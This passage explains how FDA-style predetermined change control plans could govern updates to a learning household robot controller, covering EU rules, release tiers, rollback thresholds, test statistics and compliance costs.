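The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

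In its guidance on plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts:

- a description of modifications, which sets out the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain, test and release each change
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks

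An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. The main difference from the Machinery Regulation is that the FDA reviews the plan, whereas a robot maker can often rely on one that nobody outside the company has approved.

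### What triggers a check

| Rules | What brings a component under stricter rules | Which later changes need a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | It has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function | Unplanned changes that increase risk and require new protection |
| AI Act | It has a listed use or a safety role in certain regulated products | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose |
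| FDA | The device's intended use and risk class | Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

None of these triggers depends on whether the component is an agent, so regulators can leave the dispute about agency open. The amended AI Act does mention "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is competent to assess. Systems that learn from their environment have a separate code. An assessor might therefore need different expertise for an agentic system, but the label doesn't determine whether the system needs assessing.

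### A change plan for the carrying controller

A company could write a plan like the FDA's for its carrying controller even where no law requires one. The plan would begin with what may change, in this case the controller's parameters, which would be retrained monthly on plates, glasses and cutlery. The output limit, the list of commands and the top speed would stay fixed.

Every new version then goes through the same trials, with a mannequin in place of the child. Some trials use unfamiliar kitchens, including one with a white sink and a steel hob. Testers also count how often the output limit has to block a proposed movement, because a controller can pass every trial while leaning on its limit. The results decide what happens next:

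| Change | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the same objects, with every test passed | Automatic release, to 5% of robots first |
| Retraining that lowers a test score or brings the arm closer to people | A person reviews the recordings, and the company retests before release |
| New commands, higher speeds or new objects, such as hot pans | A new risk assessment, new tests and a new approval |
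| Any change to the output limit | A new approval of the limit and the controller together |

Learning during a task needs its own rule. The plan could let the controller adjust only its grip force, within a range that testers have already tried, and reset the force after each task.

The plan should compare each version with the one that people originally approved, as well as with last month's. Suppose the plan allowed each update to let a robot arm pass 5% closer to people than the previous version did. An arm that originally passed 50 centimetres away could pass 27 centimetres away after 12 updates (50 × 0.95¹²), although no single change looked large.

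Even an update that passes may fail in real homes, so the plan must also say when to restore the old version. One injury should be enough, but less serious signs need a threshold. Suppose the approved version triggers the output limit on 2 trips in 1,000, and the first group of robots makes 3,000 trips a day, so the company expects about 6 triggers a day. If it restores the old version at 15 triggers in a day, and triggers occur independently, chance alone would cause this on about one day in 700. An update that tripled the trigger rate would reach the threshold on its first day about 79% of the time, but one that doubled it would do so only about 23% of the time, so the company should also track triggers over longer periods.

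When a company restores an earlier version of the controller, it should also restore the matching versions of the planner and any monitor. The planner may have adapted to the newer controller, and the monitor may have been trained on that controller's activations. Each robot should keep the old files on board in case its connection fails, and should switch versions only when its hands are empty.

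### Cost and slower safety fixes

Testing for rare dangers takes many trials. If a controller completes n independent trials without a dangerous movement, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such movements is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. At 20 seconds each, that is about 17 hours of robot time for every update. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials, which would keep one robot running continuously for more than two months. Twenty robots could finish in three and a half days, but a small company may not have that many available.

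The European Union estimates that about 98% of firms in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and it asks notified bodies to consider reducing their fees for them. It also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because it found that late standards and missing national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. A change plan reduces some of these costs by letting one approval cover many updates. But a company could also save money by freezing its controller and leaving known faults in place, especially if "self-evolving" is interpreted to cover only systems that learn after sale.

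The objection that retesting delays safety fixes is more serious. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 30 trips a day, and a fault makes them drop a glass near someone once in 10,000 trips. That is three dropped glasses a day. If retesting the repaired controller takes two weeks, the robots will drop 42 more glasses near people before the repair arrives.

While it tests, the company can restore an older version that lacks the fault, lower the speed limit, or stop the planner from calling the controller for glasses. Under the European Union's machinery rules, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product breaks the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. A change plan could therefore include a fast route for updates that only restrict what the robot does, with a short test before release and the full tests afterwards. The short test is still necessary because even stopping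 the arm at the wrong moment can cause harm.
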